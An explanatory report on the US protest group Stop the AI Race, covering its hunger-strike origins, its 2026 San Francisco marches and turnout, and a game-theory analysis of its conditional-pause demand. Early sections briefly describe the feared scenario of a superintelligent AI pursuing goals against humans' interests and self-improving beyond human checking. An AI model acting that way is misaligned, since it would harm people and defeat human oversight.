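# The Stop the AI Race protest movement in the United States

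## Who Stop the AI Race are and how the group began

Stop the AI Race is a protest group in the United States. It wants the companies building the most capable artificial intelligence to promise to stop developing more powerful models if all their competitors do the same. Michaël Trazzi, a French filmmaker and former AI safety researcher, founded the group. It held its first march in San Francisco on March 21, 2026, with close to 200 people by the organizers' count. It has marched several times since, and in November 2026 it also called for a treaty between the United States and China.

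The group is small and has a narrow demand. But journalists tend to conflate it with PauseAI and Stop AI, two older groups with similar names and different aims, and with the much larger public opposition to data centers and to AI in workplaces and schools.

### The race, and the fear behind it

An AI model is a computer program that has learned from enormous amounts of data how to do things like write text or code. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of ability reached so far, so last year's frontier model may not count as one today. People in the field call the companies that develop frontier models "labs", although some are now very large businesses. The most relevant labs here are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI.

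The protesters worry mainly about where these labs are heading. Morgan (2026), who spent time with San Francisco activists for the magazine UnHerd, gives the usual definitions. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that surpasses human abilities. One argument that superintelligence would be dangerous is that a system far more capable than people could pursue goals that do not quite match theirs, at their expense. Another is that somebody could deliberately use such a system to fight a war or spread disease. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also expressed concern in May 2023, when they signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

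Trazzi focuses mainly on the step of automated AI research, in which AI does the work of building better AI. Improving a model takes a lot of labor, including thinking up experiments, writing and running the code, and interpreting the results. The more of this work AI does, the less a lab's pace depends on how many good researchers it can hire. Each better model could also help more in building the next one, so progress could accelerate, perhaps beyond the point where people can check what they are building. According to Futurism, Trazzi told local reporters at the March protest that AI able to automate AI research and improve itself "could be a danger to the human race, especially human extinction."

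The word "race" refers to the reason labs give for not slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. A lab that slows down alone loses customers and investors while its rivals build the dangerous systems anyway, and a lab that carries on while the others slow down pulls ahead. So each lab carries on, even if it would rather everyone stopped. Some of the people who feel this most strongly work at the labs. Leo Gao of OpenAI, whom Axios quoted, likened a self-accelerating surge in AI ability to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race."

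Countries face a similar problem. Fortune (2026) reported a long-held belief that a pause would hand China an advantage. Alex Zhao, another OpenAI researcher, compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could drive governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited both commercial and national competition. Stop The AI Race (2026) quoted him on an early version of the page for its first march, where he described the "incredible market race" that keeps him up at night and said he cannot slow down because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar ..." The group more or less accepts this account of the labs' position. It called the race reckless but said that slowing down would take coordination and that no company could do it alone.

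### Michaël Trazzi and the hunger strikes of September 2025

Trazzi came to protest fairly late. In *I'm on a hunger strike outside DeepMind's office in London*, an essay Business Insider wrote from a conversation with him, Trazzi (2025) recalled that AI systems had not been particularly dangerous in 2019. By 2025 he feared that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were getting close to being dangerous. He was then 29 and came from Saint-Cloud, just outside Paris. He had studied computer science and AI in Paris before working on AI safety, the research field that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

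Trazzi moved from research into media and built an audience before the protest group began. He started a YouTube channel and a podcast on AI safety, and later made short films and a documentary about AI policy in the United States. A grant supported his short videos. In a progress report to donors on the funding site Manifund, he reported about 2.4 million views on YouTube and TikTok in one two-week period, and 18,000 TikTok followers. He was also a fellow of the Frame, an eight-week program that trains online video makers to explain AI safety to a general audience.

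The idea for the hunger strike came from Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old activist. On September 1, 2025, he put a folding chair and a chalkboard outside Anthropic's offices on Howard Street in San Francisco and stopped eating. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that he took electrolytes and vitamins but no calories. His strike lasted 30 days. In April 2022, he had gone on a two-week hunger strike over climate change outside the offices of the mayor of Miami-Dade County.

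Trazzi followed within the week. On September 6, Remmelt (2025) reposted Trazzi's opening statement in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind*. Standing outside Google DeepMind's building in London, Trazzi said that "we are in an emergency" and declared his support for Reichstadter. A third man, Denys Sheremet, then joined Trazzi there and made a similar statement. The length of the London fasts is less certain than that of Reichstadter's, but Trazzi was on his fourth day when he spoke to Business Insider for the essay.

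The protesters in the two cities made rather different requests. Reichstadter called on Anthropic's management, directors and employees to stop at once, whatever anyone else did. Trazzi's opening statement was nearly as broad, asking everyone at DeepMind to do everything they could to stop the race. But when a reporter asked what he wanted, he gave a narrower request. According to Business Insider's *The threat of 'superhuman' AI has sparked hunger strikes outside the offices* (2025), he wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that DeepMind would release no more frontier models if the other frontier labs also stopped. If enough leaders said so publicly, he argued, "then you get global coordination around a pause."

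That is broadly what Stop the AI Race later demanded, but in 2025 Trazzi spoke of releasing models, so a lab could keep its promise while building stronger systems for its own use. By March 2026 he was asking labs to stop developing them, which would rule that out but make a promise harder for outsiders to check.

Neither company responded publicly to the strikers at the time, though Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes. Morgan reports that Reichstadter ended his fast with an angry message about corrupt governments that protect the companies. Trazzi had asked for a single sentence, and he began looking for more people to make the same request.

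### The march of March 21, 2026

Hassabis gave Trazzi something to build on in January 2026, when he said at Davos that he would be open to a pause if everyone else joined. By February, organizers had put up a page inviting people to a march under the name Stop the AI Race. They wrote on it that "public pressure works," but gave no evidence beyond the order of events that the hunger strike had influenced Hassabis. They planned to make the same request of Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Also in February, Anthropic gave them a second reason to march when it dropped a commitment to pause if its AI became too dangerous.

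Stop The AI Race (2026) gave the route on the final version of the page. Marchers would gather at noon outside Anthropic, on the street where Reichstadter had fasted, and hear half an hour of speeches from one o'clock. They would then walk south to OpenAI in Mission Bay for more speeches, west to xAI in the Mission District for short ones, and finish with a celebration in Dolores Park. The group promised a peaceful, nonviolent march and called the DeepMind strike "our Google DeepMind protest." It therefore traces its beginnings to the London strike, when it had no name and, as far as the record shows, no more than a couple of people.

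Most of those who marched in March came out of an existing network. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, a run of short forum posts, listed the coalition two days beforehand:

- Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*
- David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal who had recently founded Evitable, an organization that informs and organizes the public about large-scale risks from AI
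- Will Fithian, a professor at Berkeley
- people from PauseAI, from QuitGPT, a campaign to get users to drop ChatGPT, and from Humans First, a political advocacy group

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of PauseAI, also gave a speech. Reichstadter came too.

The safest estimate of turnout seems to be between 100 and 200 people. Trazzi expected about 140. The group's event page lists 189 people under "Went," but that figure comes from online registrations, not a head count, and leaves out anyone who used a second, anonymous sign-up page. Futurism reported nearly 200. Republic World's *Stop the AI Race* (2026) mentioned only "dozens," and Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* gave a range of "between a few dozen and a couple hundred people."

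Trazzi called it the biggest AI safety protest in American history, which is quite possibly true, because earlier ones had been very small. A reporter for Transformer, which covers AI policy, was less impressed, describing an earnest crowd, mostly men and nearly all white, that would have fitted into a couple of subway cars. The signs included a wish that the companies' GPUs, the chips that run AI, would "chip and shatter" and a dig at leaders who are not "consistently candid," the phrase OpenAI's board used when it fired Altman in 2023. These jokes are for people who already follow the industry closely, which fits the reporter's larger complaint that the movement was still mostly talking to its own supporters.

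### PauseAI and Stop AI

Futurism opened its report by wrongly saying that the marchers wanted a complete stop to AI development. They had asked each company to promise that it would stop if the others did too. Stop AI wants something closer to a complete and permanent stop, at least for the most advanced systems.

PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, is an international network of local groups. It wants governments to agree on a temporary pause in training the most powerful general AI systems, and it does not let its members break the law. The American branch, PauseAI US, is a legally separate organization with its own leaders.

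Stop AI wants a permanent, binding international ban on both AGI and superintelligence, and its members have blocked and chained shut the doors of office buildings. Sam Kirchner and Reichstadter founded the group in 2024. PauseAI says they did so because PauseAI would not allow them to take illegal action, according to Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*.

Stop the AI Race differs from both in that it first asked the heads of the companies for a conditional pledge. The idea did not originate with Trazzi. On the page for a London march, PauseAI also asked the chief executives of the top labs to back a "pause in principle" as a first step to a global treaty, and said it had been making that call for two years before Hassabis responded. Stop the AI Race used the same phrase on its early event page.

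The groups are also easy to confuse because some of the same people have been involved in more than one. Reichstadter met Kirchner through PauseAI, founded Stop AI with him, left it in August 2025 amid internal disputes, held an independent hunger strike outside Anthropic in September, and marched with Trazzi's group the following spring. But the distinction matters to the groups, because treating all three as one would mean blaming people for an incident they had no part in. In November 2025, Kirchner hit Stop AI's new leader during an argument over money, reportedly said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me," and disappeared. OpenAI locked down its offices. Stop AI expelled him and reaffirmed its commitment to nonviolence, while PauseAI stated that it had no affiliation with him or his organization.

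### Size, staff and money

Trazzi founded Stop the AI Race and is its most visible spokesman. There is no clear public record of how many people work on it, whether it pays any of them, what it spends, or whether it has a legal form of its own. The grant for his videos predates the group and does not show how the group pays for its marches. More is known about PauseAI, which started as volunteers working in their free time and has been a registered nonprofit foundation since February 2024.

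Turnout is a poor guide to the group's size because other groups join its marches. Before a second march, in July 2026, Trazzi expected about 200 people from 13 groups. Trazzi also relayed an estimate by the blogger Scott Alexander that around half of the participants came from AI safety circles and the other half from groups like those opposing data centers. The core organizers could be a handful of people.

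The group probably doesn't have much money. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots organizations very underfunded compared with the rest of the AI safety world. Gates used to run one and was appealing for donations, so the judgment isn't neutral, but a fundraiser by PauseAI US, a similar but better-established group, also suggests that money is short. PauseAI US wanted $10,000 for two years of software to help supporters phone their members of Congress, and its appeal showed $6,375 from nine donors.

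## The protests of 2026 in San Francisco and New York, and how many came

After its march in March, Stop the AI Race held at least three more protests in San Francisco. The July protest was probably its largest so far, and the November one drew about as many people as the first. Activists also protested against AI companies in New York several times in 2026, but other groups organized the protests there that are clearly documented.

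### July 11: from OpenAI to Google DeepMind

The group planned its second march for June 27 but held it on Saturday, July 11. On the event page, Stop the AI Race promised "the biggest march to end the AI race, ever" and left the route open because it might depend on turnout. The group again addressed the heads of three labs, this time with Hassabis in place of Musk.

*Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) covers the protest in photographs for the local news site Mission Local. People met outside OpenAI's headquarters in Mission Bay, crossed the Fourth Street bridge behind a large "Stop the AI Race" banner, and walked to Anthropic and then to Google DeepMind. PauseAI's supporters brought a giant orange banner. Another banner read "AI is not inevitable," a broader message than Stop the AI Race's request for a conditional pledge.

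Sloan (2026) wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he would not have joined a march against AI in general, but came because the "elegance" of this narrow demand impressed him. His is only one account, but it suggests that a precise demand can attract people who are put off by the wider opposition to AI.

Reports of the July turnout range from over 100 to about 400, and Hunter wrote "hundreds." Some of these figures may not conflict, since a crowd of 250 is both "over 100" and "hundreds." The rest of the gap could come from when and where people counted, since people join and leave a march with several stops. According to a participant's essay, *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, about 50 marchers were at the celebration in Dolores Park after the March protest, and another hundred or so had been on the march. A count taken only in the park would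 have included about a third of the crowd. The July crowd may have thinned in the same way, as Sloan's description of the route ends at Anthropic, one stop before Google DeepMind.

At least 200 people probably came in July. Hunter was there, and Trazzi, the organizer, had expected about 200. The figure of 400 is possible, but it would be twice the turnout Trazzi had hoped for.

### September 17: outside Dreamforce

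The next protest was much smaller. It took place on the last day of Dreamforce, the annual San Francisco conference of the software company Salesforce. The local television station KTVU reported about two dozen protesters (Torrez, 2026, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*), and the New York Post reported "a few dozen." The protesters walked from OpenAI to Anthropic, whose offices are next to the conference site, and then to City Hall.

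These two figures are close enough that the difference hardly matters. Torrez published the story early in the morning without a crowd figure and added one before 11 a.m., so the KTVU figure could also exclude people who joined later.

The date probably explains much of the drop from July. September 17 was a Thursday, and the group's marches in March, July and November all fell on Saturdays. Few people with ordinary jobs can march on a Thursday morning. The organizers presumably accepted a smaller turnout to reach the conference crowd, which the Post put at more than 40,000 over the week.

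At City Hall, the protesters wanted local officials to declare an emergency over AI. Until then, the group had mostly made requests of company heads, who can decide to stop training a model. A city government has much less power over that decision, so a declaration would probably have been mainly symbolic.

Critics suspected an organized campaign despite the small turnout. Welborn (2026), in *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots*, shared a piece on the conservative site HotAir by Leslie Eastman of the blog Legal Insurrection. Eastman thought the custom T-shirts and carefully prepared message pointed to "something other than a grassroots movement." This is weak evidence, because a small volunteer group can afford to print T-shirts, and a well-funded campaign would probably have drawn more than a few dozen people.

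### November 14: a treaty between the United States and China

On Saturday, November 14, about 150 people gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters, according to the news agency AFP, which had a correspondent there. Skai.gr published a Greek version of the AFP report the next morning, *«Φρένο» στην κούρσα της AI ζητούν διαδηλωτές έξω από την OpenAI* (2026).

The organizers chose the date because Donald Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet the following Thursday in Shenzhen, China, where the leaders of the 21 Pacific Rim economies in the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) were gathering. The protesters wanted the two presidents to negotiate a treaty banning the development of superintelligence. In March, the group had asked chief executives to promise a conditional pause. A treaty was a much bigger request because it would require two rival governments to agree on what to ban.

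Trazzi told the crowd he was afraid that American and Chinese companies would soon develop an AI intelligent enough to kill everyone there, including him. Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer, said the protesters were appealing to both countries because China would get ahead if only the United States slowed down.

The November protesters chanted that they wanted to hit the brakes and did not want an AI race. One placard said that nobody wins a race towards a cliff, and another called AI a weapon of mass destruction. At least some of the crowd also chanted against a "robot war," a slogan about military AI that protesters had used outside OpenAI earlier in the year. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* described that earlier protest, where a small crowd objected to military AI and government surveillance. The November protesters, however, were asking for a treaty on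 superintelligence.

Marches reportedly took place on the same day in Washington, New York, Toronto, Montreal and Paris. If so, this was the most widespread action the group had taken part in. No head counts seem to have been published for those five cities, so each march could have drawn ten people or several hundred.

The presidents did not take up the proposal in public. Trump vowed at the summit to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, Castillo and Kurtenbach reported in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics* (2026). Xi wanted the countries to work together on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

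### What happened in New York

Accounts of the movement concentrating its New York demonstrations near OpenAI's offices in SoHo, in lower Manhattan, are unconfirmed. No report of a Stop the AI Race protest in SoHo seems to give a date, an organizer or a turnout. The march of November 14 is the best candidate for a New York protest by the group, but its location and size are unclear.

The SoHo story may have come from an event that other groups planned for Friday, May 15. QuitGPT, Luddites of NYC and SunriseNYC invited people to a "ClosedAI Block Party" in Sara D. Roosevelt Park, a short walk east of SoHo (*Closed AI*, 2026). They promised music, food, and stations for making art and for "switching off of big tech." QuitGPT had also been part of the coalition behind the San Francisco march in March, so a reader could easily have mistaken the party for a Stop the AI Race event.

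But the hosts wanted to close OpenAI "for GOOD," whatever its competitors did. They accused the company of buying political influence through donations to Trump and spending against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York. They also accused it of trying to replace workers and of building surveillance tools for the Pentagon. The invitation did not mention human extinction or a race between labs, and it is not evidence of how many people came.

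On November 9, members of Climate Defenders, New York Communities for Change and Planet Over Profit occupied the lobby of Anthropic's New York office. The company was preparing its initial public offering, its first sale of shares to the public. Pak, who photographed the protest, estimated in *Activists take over the Anthropic lobby in NYC* (2026) that about a dozen people went inside while another dozen or two protested in the street. Police arrived after about 15 minutes and told everyone to leave. Five protesters stayed, knowing the police would arrest them.

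Ten days later, several dozen people rallied against the IPO outside the Nasdaq building in Times Square. Four then sat down at the entrance, and police arrested them. *Protestors against Anthropic IPO arrested after rally in Times Square* (Pak, 2026) lists New York Communities for Change, Planet Over Profit, the climate group Sunrise Movement, the AIDS activist group ACT UP and RAD Collective as sponsors or participants. The speakers talked about the environmental cost of AI, its effects on health care, and the part they believed Anthropic's technology had played in the killing of schoolchildren in the Iran war.

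Pak did not name Stop the AI Race among the groups at either protest. The demand to block one company's share sale also does not fit well with the position of Trazzi's group. Blocking the sale would make it harder for that company to raise money while its rivals carried on, and the group has argued from the beginning that no lab can be expected to slow down alone. Some people may support both campaigns.

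The largest of these New York protests had several dozen people, fewer than the San Francisco marches of July and November. Even if the New York protests counted towards the group's record, they would not make the city its main base.

### Whether the protests grew

The table puts the group's four San Francisco protests side by side.

| Date in 2026 | Where | Turnout | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
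| Saturday, March 21 | Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI | close to 200 | organizers |
| | | about 150 | a participant, in *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history* |
| Saturday, July 11 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | "hundreds" | Hunter, Mission Local |
| | | over 100 to about 400 | range across reports |
| Thursday, September 17 | OpenAI, Anthropic, City Hall | about two dozen | Torrez, KTVU |
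| | | "a few dozen" | New York Post |
| Saturday, November 14 | OpenAI | about 150 | AFP, in Skai.gr |

These figures do not show steady growth. If the participant's estimate for March is right, about as many people came then as in November. July looks like a real peak, but 13 groups were due to take part, so some of the increase may have come from allies who did not return.

The counts are also too rough to show a modest change. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026), a local television report on the march in March, mentioned only "dozens" of people outside Anthropic. Reports differ so much that a rise or fall of 50 people from one march to the next would mean very little.

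The case for growth is stronger when measured by the number of cities with protests, which rose from one in March to as many as six in November. The group has also gained endorsements, including one from the National Union of Healthcare Workers. A union has members, staff and organizing experience, which a new protest group mostly lacks. But an endorsement takes little effort, and it will matter mainly if the union's members start coming to the marches. The November protest in the group's home city drew 150 people, which does not suggest that many members have done so yet.

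Other protests against AI became regular in the second half of the year. In August, 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). In September, protesters gathered outside a G20 event in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Tech CEOs want the world to embrace AI*, took as a sign of the industry's "growing popularity problem." In October, a nationwide protest called for a freeze on rapid AI development, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered it outside OpenAI. These protests are evidence that more kinds of people are willing to protest against AI companies. They are much weaker evidence of support for Stop the AI Race, because most of the protesters were asking for something else.

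PauseAI, which has been organizing for longer than Stop the AI Race and makes a similar request of the labs, held a "March Against the Machines" in London in early 2026 with another group, Pull the Plug. PauseAI planned the march with the police to make it legal and suitable for families, and ended it with an assembly where people could discuss how AI made them feel. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) put the turnout at 500, more than the highest figure for San Francisco in July. Intelligibberish is an obscure website, so the number needs some caution, but the largest AI safety protest in the United States was not necessarily large by the standards of other countries. PauseAI rallied in London again on November 21, a week after the San Francisco protest. There does not seem to be a published head count for that rally, so it is unclear whether PauseAI's numbers have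 grown since the spring.

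## The group's demand: labs should pledge to pause if all the others do

By the July march, Stop the AI Race had reduced its demand to one sentence. In the version Sloan quoted, the group demanded that the chief executive of every major lab "publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" on condition that "every other major lab in the world credibly does the same." A lab that made this commitment could keep training models until the others stopped too.

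### What the words cover

The group wants chief executives to make the pledge publicly. That makes the demand easy to understand, but a chief executive can't always bind a company. OpenAI's board fired Altman in 2023, though he soon returned, and Hassabis runs a division of Google, whose leadership could overrule him. The group's event pages do not name Mark Zuckerberg of Meta or the head of any Chinese lab, although a worldwide pause would need at least some of them to join.

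"Development" means building a model, whether or not the company releases it to the public. Business Insider described Trazzi as asking DeepMind only to stop releasing models, but he probably meant development all along. In a forum discussion during the hunger strike, he wrote that he wanted Hassabis to say DeepMind would "halt the development of frontier AI models" if the other major companies agreed to do so.

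The meaning of "credibly" is less clear, because the group has not published a standard, at least not on its event pages. The word could mean anything from an announcement that rivals believe to inspectors with access to every large data center. In February, Stop the AI Race wrote that independent auditors would make sure the labs complied. Its page for the same march later left out both the auditors and the word "credibly," although Trazzi kept the word in his own post two days before the event.

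The group has also been inconsistent about which labs would have to agree to pause. Its pages sometimes refer to "every other lab" and sometimes to every other major one. Taken literally, "every other lab" would let a ten-person start-up block a worldwide pause. In July, Trazzi asked for a promise that would apply if every other major AI company "(and China)" did the same. Since China is not a company, the condition was clearer in *Open Thread 441*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, which described it as all the other major companies, including the Chinese ones. A sensible test for including a company might be whether it could reach the frontier while the others were pausing.

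The demand also sets no length for the pause and no condition for ending it. The February page quoted Amodei's wish for "5 to 10 years" only as evidence that he wanted more time. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier paper by Alaga and Schuett, proposed a more specific scheme. A developer would pause certain work whenever one of its models failed tests for dangerous abilities, and other developers would then be notified and pause too. A lab would at least know which danger it had to deal with before starting again. Stop the AI Race's demand doesn't require agreement on such tests, but it includes no comparable condition for resuming work.

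### What would stop and what would carry on

A pause would stop new training runs for models that are larger or more general than today's. In a training run, a company's computers adjust a model over weeks or months to make it better at its tasks. People could keep using existing models. Companies could keep building narrow AI, such as a program that only predicts the shapes of proteins, and researchers could keep studying how to make existing models safe.

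Sloan stressed that the marchers were not trying to outlaw language models. He cited Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who often says that if development stopped immediately, businesses and researchers would still need decades to absorb what is already available. That weakens the worry that a pause would sacrifice most of AI's benefits, though people waiting for a cure that only a better model could find would still have to wait.

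Much of the labs' work is hard to classify as either frontier development or ordinary product work. Besides training new models, labs improve finished ones by training them further, connecting them to better tools or giving them more time to work on each problem. If the pause covered all of this, it would restrict much ordinary product work, but if it covered none of it, a lab could make its AI much more capable without starting a new model. Safety research is also hard to classify, because researchers can test some ideas only by training a new model.

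The one-sentence demand does not mention automated AI research, which is Trazzi's main fear. A lab could use the pause to have its existing models design their successor, then start training it the day the pause ended.

### The argument for a conditional promise

The case for the pledge starts with warnings from people at the labs. Trazzi told reporters at the March protest that "the lab CEOs themselves" say the risk is real, according to Futurism. By September, he could have made a stronger case. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, who believed that no lab had "solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

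Lab leaders also say they keep going because their rivals do. Amodei told an audience at Davos that he would meet Hassabis "right now" and agree to pause if coordination were possible, according to the group's February page. Over the summer, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier," which said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure," Axios reported.

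If competition is the only thing stopping a lab from pausing, its leader should have no trouble promising to pause if every other lab does. The lab would lose no customers in the meantime, because it could keep racing until all the others had joined. A leader who refused would have to give some other reason for racing. The pledge could therefore show whether leaders mean what they say, even if no pause ever followed. Mehta (2026), in *You Should Come to The AI Protest*, told lab employees that their companies had "gestured at this in principle" without committing to it.

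The demand's weak point is that it assumes only competition keeps labs from pausing. A chief executive could think the danger is serious and still believe that the benefits justify going ahead, or that they would handle the technology better than most. Making the pledge also carries some risk. Investors might pay less for a company that could have to stop developing its main product, and competitors who agree to hold back products can run into antitrust law. But these risks are small compared with those of stopping alone.

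Sloan reached the same demand without assuming that AI is likely to kill everyone. In his view, nobody in the debate disputes that AI is powerful, that no one really understands how it works, and that it has profound effects on the economy and people's minds that are very hard to plan for. He thought such a technology called for caution on a scale of "countries and years." Even if the danger turned out to be less than existential, he wrote, a pause would prove that people can still make choices about powerful technology instead of having to accept whatever the market produces.

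"Nobody" is probably too strong, and someone could accept all of Sloan's facts and still conclude that the best way to understand AI is to keep building it. But his argument can persuade people who find talk of extinction far-fetched. He also liked that the protesters had a real objective that companies could conceivably meet, which he considered rare in a protest movement.

### A worked example with two labs

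Whether promises would be enough depends on what a lab gains by breaking one. Suppose there are only two labs, and each can either pause or race. If both pause, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1, because they share the danger and neither pulls ahead. If only one races, the lab that pauses gets 0. The result depends on how many points the lab that races alone gets, and the table compares 4 with 2.

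| | If racing alone pays 4 | If racing alone pays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both labs pause | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races, one pauses | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2 for the racer, 0 for the other |
| Both labs race | 1 each | 1 each |
| Best choice if the other lab pauses | race | pause |
| Best choice if the other lab races | race | race |

If a lab gets 4 points for racing alone, each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Axios described. Both labs would prefer the 3 points they each get if both pause to the 1 point they each get if both race. But even after they promise to pause, either can gain a point by cheating while the other pauses, so the promise needs enforcement. If auditors catch half of all cheats, the penalty must exceed 2 points for cheaters to lose points on average.

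The honest lab can impose some of that penalty itself by going back to racing. Suppose the auditors report every three months. A lab that cheats gets 4 points in the first quarter and 1 in the second, for a total of 5, while each lab gets 6 over the two quarters if both keep their word. So a pause might hold without fines, as long as the auditors catch cheating quickly. But this stops working if a three-month lead is enough to win for good. Trazzi fears that automated AI research could make progress that fast, and if he is right, a pause would be more urgent and harder to enforce.

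When racing alone has a payoff of 2, each lab would rather pause, provided the other does too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can leave to catch a hare alone. The problem is whether each lab trusts the other to pause. Let *q* be the probability that the other lab pauses. The expected payoff is then 3*q* for pausing and 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*, for racing. Pausing is the better choice when *q* is more than one half, and a public promise might be enough to make a rival that confident.

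The protesters mostly assume that the labs are in a stag hunt, where each would prefer to pause if the others did. The group wrote on its February page that "very few people are in favor of the current AI arms race," and Trazzi expects a superintelligent system to be deadly to its makers as well as everyone else, which would make winning the race worth very little. Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made a similar case in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), arguing that going fast "is not clearly good, even selfishly," however hard the companies appear to be racing. Still, the protesters' request for auditors suggests that they do not entirely trust the labs to see things this way.

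Which game a lab is playing can depend on how likely it thinks it is to lose control of its AI. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if the lab keeps control and 0 if it doesn't, and the other payoffs stay the same. If the lab sees a 50% chance of losing control, racing alone is worth 2 on average, and it would rather join a pause. At 10%, racing alone is worth 3.6, and it would rather race. The tipping point is 25%. Two chief executives could therefore both sincerely call the risk grave, but if their estimates fell on opposite sides of 25%, only one would keep an unenforced promise to pause.

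Real labs also differ more than the two in the example. A pause freezes the ranking, which favors the lab in front. A company that has just spent billions on catching up may value a joint pause at far less than 3.

### When the promise would take effect

Even if labs promised to pause when the others do, one would still have to go first. Two labs could both make that promise and keep racing indefinitely without breaking it, because neither would have to stop until the other did.

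A reader commenting on *You Should Come to The AI Protest* suggested a way around this, which they called a "self-ratifying commitment." Each lab would promise to stop developing more powerful AI once every major lab had made the same promise. The pause would start when the last lab signed, much as some treaties take effect once enough countries have ratified them. Trazzi's wording in September 2025 was close to this, since he asked DeepMind to halt if the others *agreed* to. The sentence Sloan quoted is less clear about whether agreement would be enough.

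With this version, a lab does at least as well by signing as by refusing in both columns of the table, as long as labs keep their promises. A lab that signs gets 3 if the other signs too, and 1 if it doesn't, because the race continues. A lab that refuses gets 1 either way. Even a lab that would prefer to race alone for 4 points can't do so by refusing, because its rival won't pause without it. This is probably the best argument for the demand, and it holds even in a prisoner's dilemma. The auditors matter because labs will again be tempted to cheat once the pause begins.

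### Objections to the pledge

Many objections to a pause do not apply to a conditional one. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 427* complained that the debate had mostly not moved past the false claim that a pause must be unilateral. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported one such objection to the employees' petition, from the economist Christian Catalini, who asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves. The pledge answers this objection because American labs would not stop until Chinese labs did, but that condition also makes a pause much less likely.

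Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, objected from the other side. "They could just stop," he wrote of the companies whose leaders had signed the petition. In the example, a lab that stops gets 0 while its rival races on. But the example counts only what the labs get, and a lone pause might still benefit the world if it slowed frontier AI development even slightly.

Because every lab has to join, any one of them can block the pause. This is a practical problem, because The Next Web reported that Meta's chief executive had described tight control of AI as "abandoning our values." Supporters of the pledge can reply that if every major lab but one had signed, the public, employees and lawmakers would know which company to pressure, and a government would have one company to deal with instead of six. The reader who proposed the self-ratifying version also wrote of stopping the race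 once "enough" companies had committed. Dropping the unanimity requirement would remove the veto, but the labs that signed would then have to pause while another lab kept racing, which they say they cannot do.

The group cites the commitment that Anthropic dropped in February as a reason to demand a new promise, but it is also evidence that labs do not keep such promises. Another of the group's examples, OpenAI's 2018 charter, is weaker than it looks because its promise to stop competing with a project that is closer to AGI covers only projects that share OpenAI's values and take safety seriously. OpenAI would presumably decide which projects qualify.

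Promises could still help in a stag hunt, where each lab wants to pause and only needs reassurance. They could also make backing out more embarrassing, which is why Trazzi cares a lot about the wording. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, has written that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if others verifiably did so. Trazzi replied in July that expecting is not the same as committing. He is right, but Anthropic's experience in February suggests that the two don't differ much. In a prisoner's dilemma, neither an expectation nor a commitment would be enough.

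The list of labs keeps growing, and each additional lab makes it harder to be confident that all of them will pause. Suppose a lab thinks each of its rivals is 90% likely to keep its word, independently of the others. With one rival, that is well above the one-half threshold for pausing in the stag hunt. With six, the chance that they all keep their word is about 53%. With seven, it falls to 48%, and the lab should race. A pause would also tempt new companies to enter, since the leaders would have stopped advancing. Axios pointed to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, as a way for advanced AI to spread beyond the control of any company or government.

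The best reply is that very few companies can currently afford to train a frontier model. This is a good reason to think a handful of signatures could start a pause of a year or so, but it gives less support to the idea that promises alone could hold for ten years, as chips improved and training a model of a given ability got cheaper.

### From chief executives to presidents

In March, the group was trying to get statements from chief executives. Trazzi had defended this approach during the hunger strikes, when Mikhail Samin, a critic, wrote that companies would not realistically give in to demands from a few outsiders. Trazzi answered that his request was reasonable given what Hassabis had already said about AI safety, and he thought DeepMind would grant it.

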